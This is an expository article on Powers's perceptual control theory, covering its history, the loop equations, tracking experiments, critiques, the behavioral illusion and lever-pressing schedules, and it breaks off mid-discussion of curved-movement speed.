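# Perceptual control theory: behavior as the control of perception

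## What the theory claims and where it came from

Perceptual control theory is a model of how organisms behave. William T. Powers, an American medical physicist and independent scholar, began developing it with two colleagues in the 1950s, published a first version in 1960, and set it out in full in a 1973 book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. Its central claim is that organisms vary their actions to keep what they perceive close to certain internal values, and so control their input rather than their output.

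In perceptual control theory, to control a variable is to hold it at or near some value despite influences that would otherwise move it. A driver who keeps a car at 65 miles per hour controls its speed, pressing the pedal more or less to make up for hills, headwinds and a leaking tire. Cziko (2000) points out in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* that someone who knows the speed can work out when the car will arrive but not how much fuel it will burn, because the fuel needed to keep that speed varies with the road and the weather. The driver's pressure on the pedal, which is behavior in the ordinary sense of the word, has to vary in the same way, so it is not what the driver controls.

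The observation that people vary their path to reach a fixed end is older than perceptual control theory. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, traces it to the psychologist William James, who in 1890 compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings move toward a magnet much as Romeo moves toward Juliet, but a card placed in their way stops them for good, whereas Romeo finds a way past a wall. James could not explain this, because the end lies in the future yet seems to guide present movements. A household thermostat does something similar, and its mechanism is well understood.

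### The parts of a thermostat

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20°C. The air temperature is the *controlled variable*, the aspect of the environment that the system holds near a chosen value. A sensor converts it into a *perceptual signal*, a quantity inside the system that represents some sensed aspect of its surroundings. The term implies no awareness. The setting is the *reference value*, the value at which the system keeps its perceptual signal; engineers and physiologists often call it the "set point". The thermostat subtracts the perceptual signal from the reference value to get the *error*. If the sensor reads 18°C, the 2-degree error turns on the furnace.

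The furnace's heat is the *output*, meaning what the system does to its surroundings. It warms the air, which changes the reading that started the furnace. The *feedback function* is the physical link from the output back to the controlled variable, which here depends on the ducts, the walls and the volume of the room. If someone opens a window, the cold draft is a *disturbance*, any influence on the controlled variable other than the system's own output. The temperature dips, an error appears, the furnace runs for longer, and the room stays near 20.

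A loop of this kind has *negative feedback*, meaning that an error produces output that reduces the error. "Negative" refers only to the sign. If an electrician wired the thermostat backwards, so that a warm room turned the furnace on, the feedback would be positive and the room would keep getting hotter. Cziko, in *The Engineering of Purpose*, gives a more familiar example of positive feedback, a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. Negative feedback does not guarantee good control. Wiener, in *Cybernetics*, warned that a badly designed thermostat can make the temperature of a house swing violently.

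The thermostat does not sense the window and has no need to, because the draft matters only through its effect on the temperature, which the sensor already registers. Strictly speaking, the thermostat controls the sensor's reading, not the room. If a hot lamp is placed beneath the sensor, the reading will stay at 20 or above while the room goes cold. Powers (1978) emphasized this point in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*. The device appears to control its effects on the world only because engineers shield its sensor from everything except the effect that the user cares about. Organisms are in the same position, because consequences of their actions that never reach their senses, directly or indirectly, cannot guide what they do next.

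### From bodily regulation to behavior

Physiologists first found this kind of regulation inside the body. The French physiologist Claude Bernard argued in 1878 that birds and mammals can live freely in changing surroundings because they keep their internal environment, the fluid that bathes their tissues, nearly constant. In 1926 Walter Cannon of Harvard named this constancy *homeostasis*. Blood sugar is the standard example. Cziko's *A Biological Perspective on Purpose* describes how some cells in the pancreas detect low sugar and secrete glucagon, which makes the liver release some of its stored sugar, while others detect high sugar and secrete insulin, which removes sugar from the blood.

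Bechtel and Bich (2024) argue in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* that later writers, not Bernard or Cannon, narrowed homeostasis to negative feedback toward a single set point, as in a thermostat. Cannon wrote of ranges, such as 70 to 130 milligrams of sugar per deciliter of blood, and of many overlapping mechanisms. Some physiologists now doubt that body temperature has a set point at all. One of them, Romanovsky, holds that no part of the brain compares the actual temperature with a desired one, and that the temperature settles where several independent loops balance. This matters for Powers because the reference in his model is a real signal. A body's keeping some quantity steady is consistent with such a signal but does not establish that there is one.

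Cannon was not much interested in what animals do to the world outside them. His collaborator Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist, was, and he joined forces with the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who had worked on the aiming of antiaircraft guns. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, defined behavior very broadly, as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, and then divided it up:

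| Division | On one side | On the other |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object itself supply the energy? | Active | Passive: a thrown object |
| Can one interpret the behavior as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Random: a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal correct the behavior on the way? | Feedback, or "teleological" | Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object extrapolate the path of its target? | Predictive: a cat running to where the mouse will be | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

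Each division splits only the left-hand class of the division above it. The order of a prediction depends on how many paths the predictor has to foresee. The cat has to foresee one, while someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee both the target's path and the stone's.

They admitted that "can be interpreted as directed to a goal" is vague, and used voluntary action to explain what they meant. When people decide to drink from a glass, they choose the purpose, and their muscles carry it out without a separate command to each one. They also noted that in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, the hand lifting the glass swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, as a machine does when its feedback overshoots. The resemblance is striking, but it was only an analogy and did not test their explanation.

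The paper did resolve James's puzzle. The present error causes the present movement, so no future state has to act backward in time. This made teleology, the study of behavior in terms of its ends, compatible with ordinary causation. It is less clear whether the paper also captured purpose. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected in 1953, as Bechtel and Bich note, that it left out the larger system from which the goals come.

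Wiener's *Cybernetics* followed in 1948 and gave the subject its name and much of its mathematics. Ten conferences between 1946 and 1953 drew in leading biologists, social scientists and mathematicians, but the study of behavior changed little. Meanwhile, Powers and another physicist, R. K. Clark, were working with the clinical psychologist R. L. McFarland at a Veterans Administration hospital in Chicago. After about six years, they presented a loop with all the parts described above in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960). They called the perceptual signal the "feedback signal" and proposed that people consist of many such loops, in which the output of a higher one sets the goal of a lower one.

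Powers's 1973 book extended the scheme from muscle tension to moral principles. Lindsay (1974) reviewed it in *Science*, in *Behaving Man*, and grouped it with Wiener's. He agreed that stimulus and response cannot explain the variety of ways animals reach the same end, and he described Powers's alternative as one in which the organism's aim stays constant while its trajectory varies. But he was not convinced that the proposed organization could do everything Powers claimed, and he wanted to see a mathematical analysis and a walking robot built on the plan.

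### Two mistakes about control theory

Powers's 1978 paper supplied some of the mathematics, along with six experimental demonstrations. He opened it by complaining that cybernetics had failed to change psychology because of four blunders. Two of these are the most useful for explaining how his own theory differs from its predecessors.

In 1960 the president of the Society of Engineering Psychologists dismissed control theory as a mere machine analogy, calling the servomechanism (a machine that regulates itself by feedback) a greatly oversimplified model of a few restricted aspects of human behavior. Powers replied that this gets the history backwards, because the machines were built to imitate people. Before there were automatic controllers, a person might watch a meter that showed the acidity of a liquid and make adjustments to keep the needle in place. The engineers of the 1930s who wanted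 to automate such jobs had to study what the human controller was doing, and they found that they needed components to do the perceiving, comparing and acting.

This effectively answers the word "mere", but it is weaker as evidence about what goes on in a nervous system, since an imitation can do the same job by other means. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already called it "uncritical" to suppose that designers of machines merely copy organisms, pointing out that no animal transmits by radio. Experiments on people are needed to find out whether they contain anything like a comparator.

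The other mistake is misreading the word "input" in a diagram. Wiener drew a feedback system with an arrow labeled "input" that enters from the left and meets the returning feedback at a subtractor. This arrow is the reference signal, which on a thermostat corresponds to the setting, not the air temperature. A psychologist, however, takes "input" to mean a stimulus. As Powers (1993) later put it in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, this reading makes a control system look like an ordinary device for turning stimuli into responses, with a feedback loop added on. The sensory input is in fact at the point where the feedback path branches off from the output, and the diagram does not show disturbances.

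Wiener himself was not confused, since his description of the house thermostat in the same chapter begins with "a setting for the desired room temperature". Engineers draw the reference as an input because a human user has to be able to adjust it. Powers and colleagues had already corrected the label in 1960, but in a note to their reference list, where few readers can have noticed it. The misreading had large consequences. If readers take the reference signal for a stimulus, they lose the one part of the model that could represent a purpose, and the environment appears to dictate what the organism does.

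### Who sets the reference

Nobody sets a driver the way a person sets a thermostat. Cziko notes that a car's cruise control has buttons marked "accelerate" and "coast", but a human being does not. A speed limit sign or a nervous passenger can affect the driver only through the senses, and the driver may slow down, take no notice or speed up out of spite.

A thermostat and an organism differ in what can change the setting. A user with purposes of their own changes the thermostat's, while in Powers's account some other process within the same organism, usually a higher control loop, changes the organism's. The physical location of the signal does not distinguish the two, because a thermostat also stores its setting inside its case, as Oxford University Press' *Box Extension 10.3*, a supplement to a physiology textbook, explains. Much of the dispute over whether a control system can have purposes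 in its own right depends on this difference in what can change the setting.

Powers showed that an experiment can easily hide the difference between the experimenter's purpose and the subject's. In a tracking task, a subject moves a handle to keep a cursor on a mark while a disturbance pushes the cursor about. Engineering psychologists count any distance between cursor and mark as error. But the subject could choose to hold the cursor a fixed distance to one side, and from the subject's point of view there would then be no error. The experimenter could not change that aim directly and would have to persuade the subject to aim at the mark. Since experimenters give that instruction at the outset and most subjects comply, the experimenter's purpose replaces the subject's in the analysis unnoticed. Powers wrote that natural reference signals "are not accessible from the outside". That is true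 if it means that nobody else can set them directly. Requests and instructions do change what people aim at, but only through what those people perceive and what else they want.

The theory opposes two more familiar accounts of action. One is stimulus-response psychology, which, at least in the form Powers attacked, treats behavior as the effect of a stimulus. In a 1973 article reprinted in *Living Control Systems*, Powers gave the example of a rat that has learned to press a lever when a light comes on. The rat moves right if it is to the left of the lever and left if it is to the right, so the same light precedes opposite movements but the same result. The usual explanation was that the rat's position provides further cues, which adjust the response. Powers objected that nobody had ever fully identified these cues, and that animals also succeed in situations too new for any cue to have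 acquired its influence. Not all behaviorists accepted his description of their view, and a letter to *Science* in reply called it outdated.

In planning accounts, by contrast, the brain works out in advance which movements will produce the result, then issues them as commands. In Powers's basic loop, nothing computes the movements beforehand. The driver needs to see the speedometer and have a speed to keep to, but doesn't need to forecast the wind. This is plausible for driving at a steady speed, and it requires the brain to do very little. It is less obviously right for the snake in the 1943 paper, whose strike is over before it could see that it was going to miss.

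## How one control loop works

A driver can hold a steady speed without forecasting the wind because the pressure on the pedal affects the car's speed and, at the same time, the speed the driver sees affects the pressure on the pedal. Two equations, one for each effect, are enough to work out where such a loop settles.

### The steady state

Let q be the controlled variable, o the output, d the disturbance and r the reference value. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the perceptual signal equals q and that one unit of output moves q by one unit. The environment then gives

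q = o + d

and the control system gives

o = G(r − q).

The term r − q is the error, and G is the amount of output that each unit of error produces. The *loop gain* is the factor by which the loop amplifies an error on one trip around it, so it is the product of all the gains on the way, including that of the feedback function. Since the others are all 1 here, the loop gain is simply G. Substituting one equation into the other gives

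q = (Gr + d) / (1 + G).

In a loop with a gain of 30 and a reference value of 0, a disturbance of 10 units moves q by 10/31, or about 0.32 units, instead of the full 10, because the output settles at about −9.68 and cancels the rest. With a gain of 1, q would move by 5 units, and with a gain of 100, by about 0.1.

The formula also shows why the reference value and the disturbance affect q so differently, although both enter the same loop. At a gain of 30, q changes by 30/31 of any change in the reference value but by only 1/31 of any change in the disturbance.

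Powers's 1978 paper derives a more general version, showing that the conclusion still holds when the relations are curved and the gain varies with the size of the signals, as long as the loop is stable. He wrote the gain of a negative feedback loop as a negative number, −30 in this example. A positive gain means positive feedback. At a gain of 0.9, the feedback adds nine times the disturbance's own effect, and at a gain of 1 there is no steady state. Powers expected positive feedback to be rare in living systems, because useful amplification needs a gain just below 1, and muscle fatigue would keep changing the gain.

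### Removing the rest of the error, and the cost of delay

In the loop above some error has to remain, because without an error there would be no output to oppose the disturbance. An *integrating* output gets around this by adding up the error over time. The error then determines how fast the output changes, not how large it is:

rate of change of o = k(r − q).

The output keeps changing until the error is zero and can then stay at that level. Similarly, a driver on a long hill presses the accelerator harder until the car is back up to speed, then holds the pedal there.

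The constant k determines how quickly this happens. Bourbon and Powers (1993), in *Models and their worlds*, estimated it at 8.64 per second for a person moving a cursor with a handle. At that rate, the error from a sudden disturbance of 10 units shrinks to about 0.13 units within half a second. A disturbance that keeps moving leaves an error equal to its speed divided by k. If it drifts at 10 units per second, the cursor lags by about 1.2 units.

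Delay limits how large k can usefully be, even though a larger k would seem better on both counts. Nerves and muscles take time to act, so every correction responds to an error that is already out of date. This hardly matters when the controlled variable swings slowly. When it swings fast enough, the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes the variable in the direction it is already going. Negative feedback has then become positive feedback, and swings of that speed will grow if the gain is high enough.

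An integrating output already lags by a quarter of a cycle, so the delay only has to add another quarter to bring the total lag to half a cycle. By a standard result, disturbances in such a loop die away only if k times the delay is less than π/2, or about 1.57. Parker's (2018) doctoral thesis, *An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach*, gives a delay of around 180 milliseconds for people following an unpredictable target. With that delay, k would have to stay below about 8.7 per second, and well below it to avoid prolonged wobbling.

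### Why the loop is not a chain of steps

In perceptual control theory, all parts of the loop act at the same time. Describing the loop as a sequence misses this. In such a description, the organism responds to a stimulus, the response alters the stimulus, and the altered stimulus produces the next response. Each link would then be an ordinary stimulus-response link, and psychology would seem to need no new theory.

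Powers showed that this fails when one puts numbers in. With a gain of 30 and a disturbance of 10, as before, the error is −10, so the output is −300, which puts q at −290. The next output is 8,700, which puts q at 8,710, and the one after that puts q at −261,290. The calculation settles only if the gain is less than 1 in size, and a negative feedback loop with so little gain removes less than half of any disturbance.

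The calculation goes wrong because each response finishes before any of its effects return. A real hand takes time to move, and the cursor moves with it, so the error shrinks during the movement. Powers allowed for this by letting the output move only a fraction of the way toward its computed value at each step. The best fraction is 1/(1 + G), which is 1/31 here. The output then goes to −9.68 instead of −300, and q reaches 0.32 in a single step, the same answer as before. Smaller fractions approach that answer gradually, larger ones overshoot it, and from 2/(1 + G) upward the calculation never settles. Making the steps shorter doesn't help unless the output also moves less in each one.

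This is a sound objection to the chain as a quantitative account of any high-gain loop, but it doesn't show whether people act continuously. A system that took in new information only at intervals and moved a small enough fraction of the way each time would settle just as well.

### Powers's first three experiments

Powers then tested whether people behave like a loop with high gain. A practiced subject sat in front of a screen, holding a control stick that pivoted near the elbow. A short bar of light, the cursor, moved up and down over a fixed grid of dots. The computer set the cursor's position 60 times a second by adding the stick's position to a disturbance, a smoothed random number that took about five seconds or more to complete each swing. The subject could see the cursor but not the disturbance. Powers used a different disturbance pattern in every run because a critic had suggested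 that subjects were memorizing his earlier, regular ones.

Each run began with the disturbance switched off, so that Powers could measure where the subject was holding the cursor. He took this position as the reference value. The disturbance then ran for a minute.

In Experiment 1 he asked subjects to keep the cursor level with the center row of dots. The cursor typically deviated from the reference value by about 2% of full scale, and the handle's movements mirrored the disturbance to the same accuracy. From the simulation that best fitted the data, he estimated a loop gain of at least 30 in magnitude for most practiced subjects. The gain may have been much higher, since at such gains the cursor moves too little to allow a precise estimate.

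In Experiment 2, subjects held the cursor at "some other position" of their own choosing, and did so equally well. The equipment was unchanged and Powers had not named a position, so the subject must have chosen it. In Experiment 3, subjects moved the cursor in a slow rhythm, again of their own choosing. With no disturbance, the handle and cursor moved in the same pattern. Once the disturbance began, the cursor kept its rhythm while the handle moved irregularly. Powers judged this by eye, which he admitted was not good enough for serious work.

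Experiments 2 and 3 are good evidence that people can choose a value, or even a changing pattern, and maintain it despite disturbances they cannot see. They are weaker evidence for a reference *signal* in the brain, because the reference value here is what Powers measured before the disturbance began, and he could have measured it even if no such signal existed.

### A model of a person following a target

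To get closer to the inside of the subject, researchers write a program that does the same task and compare its movements with the person's. The usual task is *pursuit tracking*, in which a target moves and the person keeps a cursor on it. Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, used a model that repeats four steps every 16.7 milliseconds:

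1. **Perception:** p = C − T. The perceptual signal p is the position of the cursor C minus that of the target T.
2. **Comparison:** e = r − p. This is the error. If the person aims to be exactly on target, r is 0.
3. **Output:** new o = old o + (Kₒ × delayed e − K_d × old o) × Δt. The output changes in proportion to the error as it was a fixed delay ago. Kₒ is the output gain, K_d is the damping constant, and Δt is the length of a step.
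4. **Cursor:** C = o. The cursor goes where the output puts it.

Bourbon and Powers's version has no delay or damping, and its fourth step adds any disturbance to the cursor. Their program ran 30 time steps a second. If the target is 10 units above the cursor, then with their k of 8.64 the cursor moves up by 10 × 8.64/30, or 2.88 units, in one time step. That leaves an error of 7.12, so the cursor moves 2.05 units in the next time step, and so on.

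The damping term makes the integration leak, pulling the output back toward zero in proportion to the output's size. This steadies a loop whose gain is high relative to its delay, but a small steady error returns because the output now settles at Kₒ/K_d times the error. In the long run, the model behaves like the simple loop with a gain of Kₒ/K_d.

The model has four adjustable numbers: the reference value, the delay, the output gain and the damping constant. A search program varies each in turn until the model's cursor stays as close as possible to the person's. The reference value stays constant during a run, although in Powers's full theory a higher loop could change it from moment to moment.

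### Three models of one person

Bourbon and Powers compared a control loop with two competing models. Their stimulus-response model moved the handle in proportion to the target's position, using the straight line that best fitted the person's data. Their "cognitive" model represented theories in which the brain issues a stored plan, and it reproduced the target pattern that the person had practiced.

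One person did the task in three conditions. The target first moved up and down at a constant speed, and the authors fitted the models to this run. Next its speed varied at random. Finally a hidden disturbance pushed the cursor about as well. The authors changed nothing in the models after the first condition, and they ran each later prediction before the person had tried the task. The correlations between the predicted and the actual handle positions were:

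| Condition | Stimulus-response | Stored plan | Control loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular target | .977 | .977 | .989 |
| Irregular target | .989 | .230 | .981 |
| Irregular target and hidden disturbance | .296 | .119 | .996 |

The last row matters most because only the control loop can detect that the cursor is off target, so only it moves the handle to bring the cursor back. The prediction was also risky, since the person could have moved the handle differently from the model.

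The weakness of the comparison is that Bourbon and Powers built both rival models themselves, and neither model receives any information about the cursor. They invited critics to supply better versions, but argued that any version that could handle the disturbance would have to compare its perceptions with some internal standard, and would therefore be a control system. That argument is fair, but it means the experiment rules out only acting without feedback. It cannot distinguish between different kinds of feedback controller, some of which also predict. Parker points out that most current theories of movement combine feedback with prediction.

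### Individual differences

Parker, Tyson and colleagues asked whether the fitted numbers describe the person or only the task. Twenty adults, averaging about 24 years old, used a joystick to follow a randomly moving target in one-minute runs. Each did 15 runs that the researchers used to build a model, 15 more in the same session, and another 15 a week later, always with a new target pattern.

The fitted numbers, most clearly output gain, differed between people but were consistent within each person over the week. A person's own model differed from the actual cursor position by an average of 2.05% of the target's range in the same session and 1.82% a week later. For models of the other participants, the averages were 2.11% and 1.91%. The advantage of a person's own model was statistically significant and held up among the 13 people who had worked at the same level of difficulty, but it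 was less than a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers suggest that practiced people converge on much the same way of doing the task.

An average miss of about 2% is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had set the difficulty so that each person stayed within 3% of the target in trial runs. A model that simply kept its cursor exactly on the target would have missed the person's cursor by about 3% or less. The study also had no hidden disturbance, so it resembles the second row of the table, where a stimulus-response rule did as well as a control loop.

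Parker and colleagues also concluded that models of movement need a reference value, because adding it to a regression raised the explained variation in the model's error from 36.5% to 41.3%. But this regression shows only that the model fits better at some estimated reference values than at others. A direct test would be to fit the model with the reference value fixed at zero and measure how much worse it did.

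### The evidence as a whole

Parker's thesis also contains a systematic review, published in revised form in 2020, of tracking studies that used perceptual control models. The review covers 13 studies with 53 participants, 20 of them from the 2017 study. The reported correlations between model and person ranged from .961 to .999. Parker concluded that people track by negative feedback, act against disturbances they cannot see, and hold reference values that vary from person to person.

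Mansell and Huddy (2018), in *The Assessment and Modeling of Perceptual Control*, present such results as an example of reliable replication in a discipline that badly needs it. The main result is certainly easy to reproduce. But the review found several limits on what it establishes:

- In five studies an author was the only participant. Parker counts Bourbon and Powers's comparison among them.
- At most four studies tested their models on runs other than those used to fit them.
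- Only three compared a control loop with a model that lacks feedback, and two of these did not specify the rival fully. None used a standard measure that corrects for the number of adjustable parameters.
- Only one study fitted the delay as part of the loop. Nearly all used unpredictable movements, which give people no opportunity to anticipate.
- Correlations are insensitive to some kinds of error, such as a cursor that is always a fixed distance off.

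Small samples matter less here than in most of psychology because the theory is about how an individual works, and a model that predicts thousands of positions for one person has passed a real test. A more serious problem is that a high correlation may just reflect good tracking. Any program that follows the target well will resemble any person who follows it well, even if the two work differently.

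The fitted constants need the same caution. Bourbon and Powers got their value of 8.64 per second from a model without delay. In a loop with a delay of 180 milliseconds, that value would be on the very edge of instability, yet their subject tracked smoothly. The value makes a delay-free program imitate this person best, but it probably isn't a property of the person's nervous system.

### Continuous or intermittent control

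Powers's loop never stops responding to error. Some physiologists think people instead use *intermittent control*, in which they take in information, plan a short movement, carry it out without feedback, and only then look again. Its characteristic sign is a *refractory period*, a short time after one response begins during which a person cannot start responding to something new.

van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues (2013), in *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control*, looked for such periods in 13 people who used a joystick to make a dot follow a target. The target jumped twice in quick succession, and the researchers measured whether the response to the second jump came late. It did if the second jump followed within 250 milliseconds when the joystick set the dot's position, within 350 when it set the dot's velocity, and within 550 when it set its acceleration. In the velocity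 and acceleration tasks, which need constant correction, the effect appeared only when the second jump reversed the direction of the first.

A continuous linear loop with a fixed delay, such as the four-step model above, would respond equally fast to both jumps. Van de Kamp and colleagues concluded that no model of that type can reproduce their data. *Interfacing sensory input with motor output* reports the same kind of late second response when people move their whole body, so the effect isn't limited to the hand. However, Powers's experiments used smooth disturbances, which people may handle differently from sudden jumps.

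Gollee, Gawthrop and colleagues (2017), in *Visuo-manual tracking*, therefore used a continuous disturbance. Twelve people controlled a dot with a joystick under several instructions, such as keeping it near the center or intervening as seldom as possible. The researchers compared how much of the power in the joystick's movements each of three models could account for:

| Model | Share of joystick power explained |
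|---|---|
| Continuous control | 8 to 48% |
| Intermittent control | 77 to 87% |
| Continuous control with added noise | about 95 to 99% |

The model with noise fit better because it had 100 extra numbers that the researchers had calculated from the same movements it was meant to explain. Gollee and colleagues call its good fit inevitable. The intermittent model used only three extra numbers: two thresholds for how wrong a prediction may become before the system takes a new sample, and a sampling delay. This is a strong result for intermittent control, although the 8% comes from the condition in which people were told to wait as long as possible, which amounts to asking them to be intermittent. Without that condition, the continuous model's range is 35 to 48%.

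These models all differ from Powers's loop. The continuous one contains a predictor and an internal model of the system it controls, so its poor score does not count directly against a loop that has neither. The intermittent model is also a feedback system that opposes disturbances and keeps its input near a goal, but it closes the loop only from time to time and relies on prediction in between. If the intermittent model is right, people still control what they perceive, but the four-step program is wrong about how they do it over fractions of a second.

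Powers could hardly have seen this in his own experiments, because his disturbance stayed below about 0.2 cycles per second. At that pace, a loop that samples every third of a second should move the handle in almost the same way as one that samples continuously. Gollee and colleagues' disturbance contained frequencies of up to 10 cycles per second, and the continuous model typically did well at the low frequencies and failed at the high ones.

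## Why stimulus and response data can mislead

When a disturbance is slow and the person controls well, the handle movements reveal little about the person, including the timing of their corrections. A psychologist who varies a stimulus and plots the response against it can get a smooth, repeatable curve whose shape depends almost entirely on the apparatus. In his 1978 paper, Powers gave the name *behavioral illusion* to the mistake of reading such a curve as a property of the organism.

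### How the organism drops out of the equation

So far, one unit of output has moved the controlled variable q by one unit. Feedback functions can have other shapes, so let F(o) be the effect that an output o has on q. With a disturbance d, the environment gives

q = F(o) + d.

If control is good, q stays close to the reference value r. Putting r in place of q and solving for the output gives

o ≈ F⁻¹(r − d).

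Here F⁻¹ is the inverse of the feedback function, which gives the output that will have a particular effect. The reference value is the only term in this equation that belongs to the organism. The equation does not describe how the organism turns an error into an output.

A psychologist who did not know about the loop would write o = f(d), call d the stimulus and take f to describe the organism. The data would fit, because the output depends on the disturbance in both equations, but the curve would have the shape of F⁻¹.

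In the earlier example, with a gain of 30, a reference value of 0 and a disturbance of 10 units, the output settled at −9.68. If the organism became twice as sensitive to error, the output would be −9.84, a change of less than 2%. If instead each unit of output moved q by only half a unit, the output would be −18.75, almost twice the original.

Powers (1971), in *A feedback model for behavior*, argued that feedback from response to stimulus can make stimulus-response laws trivial. In 1978 he gave the example of a bird whose eyes cannot move in its head, so it turns its head to follow a bug crossing its field of view. On a stimulus-response account, the bug's image moves across the retina and excites nerves, which make the muscles turn the head by exactly the right amount. Powers objected that if the head follows well, the image hardly moves, so there is almost no image motion to cause the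 turn.

The image of the bug still moves slightly, and this movement drives the bird's muscles. By geometry, turning the head and moving the bug have equal and opposite effects on the image's position. To keep the image still, the bird must therefore turn its head exactly as far as the bug moves, even if its nerves and muscles are nonlinear and change from day to day. The stimulus-response account wrongly attributes this precision to the nerves and muscles.

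The two accounts predict different behavior if the feedback function changes. Suppose an optical device made each degree of head movement shift the image by two degrees. A bird with a fixed, calibrated response would turn as far as before and overshoot, while a bird that controlled the image would turn half as far.

### The nonlinear handle

Powers did something similar with people in his Experiment 4. As in Experiment 1, they had to keep a cursor level with the center row of dots, but the computer now applied the function F(x) = Ax + Bx³ to the handle's position. Per unit of distance from the center, the handle's effect on the cursor was three times as large at the edge of the range as near the middle.

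On a scale where full handle movement is 1 and the largest disturbance it can cancel is also 1, a handle movement of x cancels a disturbance of (x + 2x³)/3. Canceling a disturbance of 0.25 therefore takes half of the handle's travel, and the other half covers disturbances from 0.25 to 1. Someone who saw only the disturbance and the handle might conclude that people respond strongly to small stimuli and ever more weakly to large ones.

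Practiced subjects produced the predicted curve. The cursor stayed as steady as before, and most subjects noticed no difference. Powers then chose A and B so that the handle moved the cursor the wrong way near the center, which made the feedback there positive. A few people complained that the handle or the computer was broken, but they jumped across the bad region and followed the predicted curve everywhere else.

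In Powers's simulation, a model with a fixed rule for turning error into output behaved as the subjects did, whether or not the rule was linear. Their behavior can therefore be explained without supposing that they quickly learned a new response.

### What correlations miss

In the tracking experiments, the correlation between the disturbance and the handle was normally above .99 in absolute value, and Powers could reach .998 in the simpler tasks. The cursor normally correlated below .1 with either of them. Yet the subject could not see the disturbance, which affected the handle only through the cursor. A researcher using these correlations to find what caused the handle movements would rule out the cursor, the one thing the subject was looking at. In short runs with several cursors, the handle could even correlate as high as .8 with a cursor that the subject was not controlling.

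This is a problem for statistical methods that infer causes from data without experiments. Many of them assume *Faithfulness*, roughly the principle that if one variable affects another, the two will be correlated. (More exactly, a correlation is zero, with or without holding other variables constant, only if the arrangement of causal links requires it.) The usual defense is that two causal routes could cancel each other exactly only by an extraordinary coincidence. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, pointed out that the function of a control system is to cancel the effects of disturbances.

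Kennaway simulated a loop with an integrating output, a constant reference value and a smooth random disturbance that changed much more slowly than the loop could respond. The correlations were:

| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and output | No | −0.999 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |

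He treated correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. Variables with no direct link are therefore almost perfectly correlated, while directly linked variables show no correlation. Longer runs and small changes to the loop's parameters do not help.

In this loop q = o + d, so anyone who measured the output and the whole disturbance could add them to recover q. But when Kennaway supposed that a tenth of the disturbance's variance went unmeasured, the correlation between the sum and q fell from 1 to 0.13, because the unmeasured part was about seven times as large as the variation left in q.

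The zero in the last row arises because, with an integrating output and a constant reference value, the output's rate of change depends only on q. Kennaway proves that a smoothly varying quantity has no correlation with its own rate of change over any period in which it starts and ends at the same value, since it has to fall as far as it rose.

But this holds whether the loop controls well or badly, so a near-zero correlation between output and controlled variable does not by itself show good control. Not all control systems produce such a correlation, either. In the simple proportional loop, the output is exactly G times the error, so with a constant reference value and no noise the correlation would be −1.

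Kennaway's conclusion applies only to methods that require Faithfulness. In his simulation, a researcher who took readings often enough could find a perfect correlation between q and the output's *rate of change*. This would be much harder with a living organism, because the researcher first has to guess which variable to measure, and the error may be too small to measure. Kennaway also notes that his results are theoretical and that nobody yet knows how badly the problem affects real data sets.

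A candle next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because it warms the sensor and the furnace runs less. Someone who did not know about the thermostat might look for a sensor that lets the furnace detect candles, but the candle affects the furnace only through the thermostat. Powers concluded that "the very basis of experimental psychology breaks down". That goes too far, because an experimenter who varies the disturbance and sees the handle move has found a real, though indirect, cause. The mistake is to take the form of that relation as a description of the person.

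### Pressing a lever for food

Powers applied the same reasoning to a standard experiment in behaviorist psychology. On a *fixed-ratio schedule*, an animal gets one food pellet for every n presses of a lever. If it presses at a rate o, food arrives at a rate o/n. Powers assumed that the animal keeps this rate at some preferred value q*, which gives

o = nq*.

A rat that prefers two pellets a minute should press 20 times a minute when each pellet requires 10 presses, and 40 times when it requires 20. Experimenters had obtained very high rates of pressing by raising this ratio of presses to pellets. If the experimenter also adds free food at a rate d, the formula becomes o = n(q* − d). At a ratio of 10, one free pellet a minute should halve the rat's pressing, and two should stop it. Powers cited work by Teitelbaum in support. On this account, the increase in pressing comes from the schedule,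 and the experimenter learns only that the animal controls its food rate and at what value.

The prediction fails at high ratios. Pressing typically rises with the ratio at first, then levels off and falls, and some animals stop altogether. Powers allowed for this only in a footnote, where he wrote that excessive effort on extreme schedules would introduce a disturbance.

Imperfect control explains part of the failure. Suppose the rat presses G times a minute for each pellet a minute that it is short. Then o = G(q* − o/n), which works out as

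o = Gnq*/(n + G).

With G at 100 and q* at 2, the rat presses about 18 times a minute at a ratio of 10, close to the ideal 20. At a ratio of 100 it presses 100 times a minute, only half the ideal 200. The loop gain is G/n, so a higher ratio lowers it, and the pressing rate comes to depend on G, a property of the rat. But in this formula the pressing rate levels off at 200 a minute and never falls. To produce a fall, the model would need to include fatigue or a second loop that limits effort. Either is plausible, but would be an ad hoc addition until someone measures it separately.

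On *interval schedules*, a press earns food only after some time has passed. Equally hungry rats that get food equally often generally press faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, except when food is frequent. How fast they press therefore cannot depend only on how far the food rate falls short of the preferred rate.

### The speed of curved movements

The most disputed use of the idea concerns how people slow down in bends. In many tasks, the speed of the hand, v, and the curvature of its path, κ, roughly obey

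v = cκ^(−1/3),

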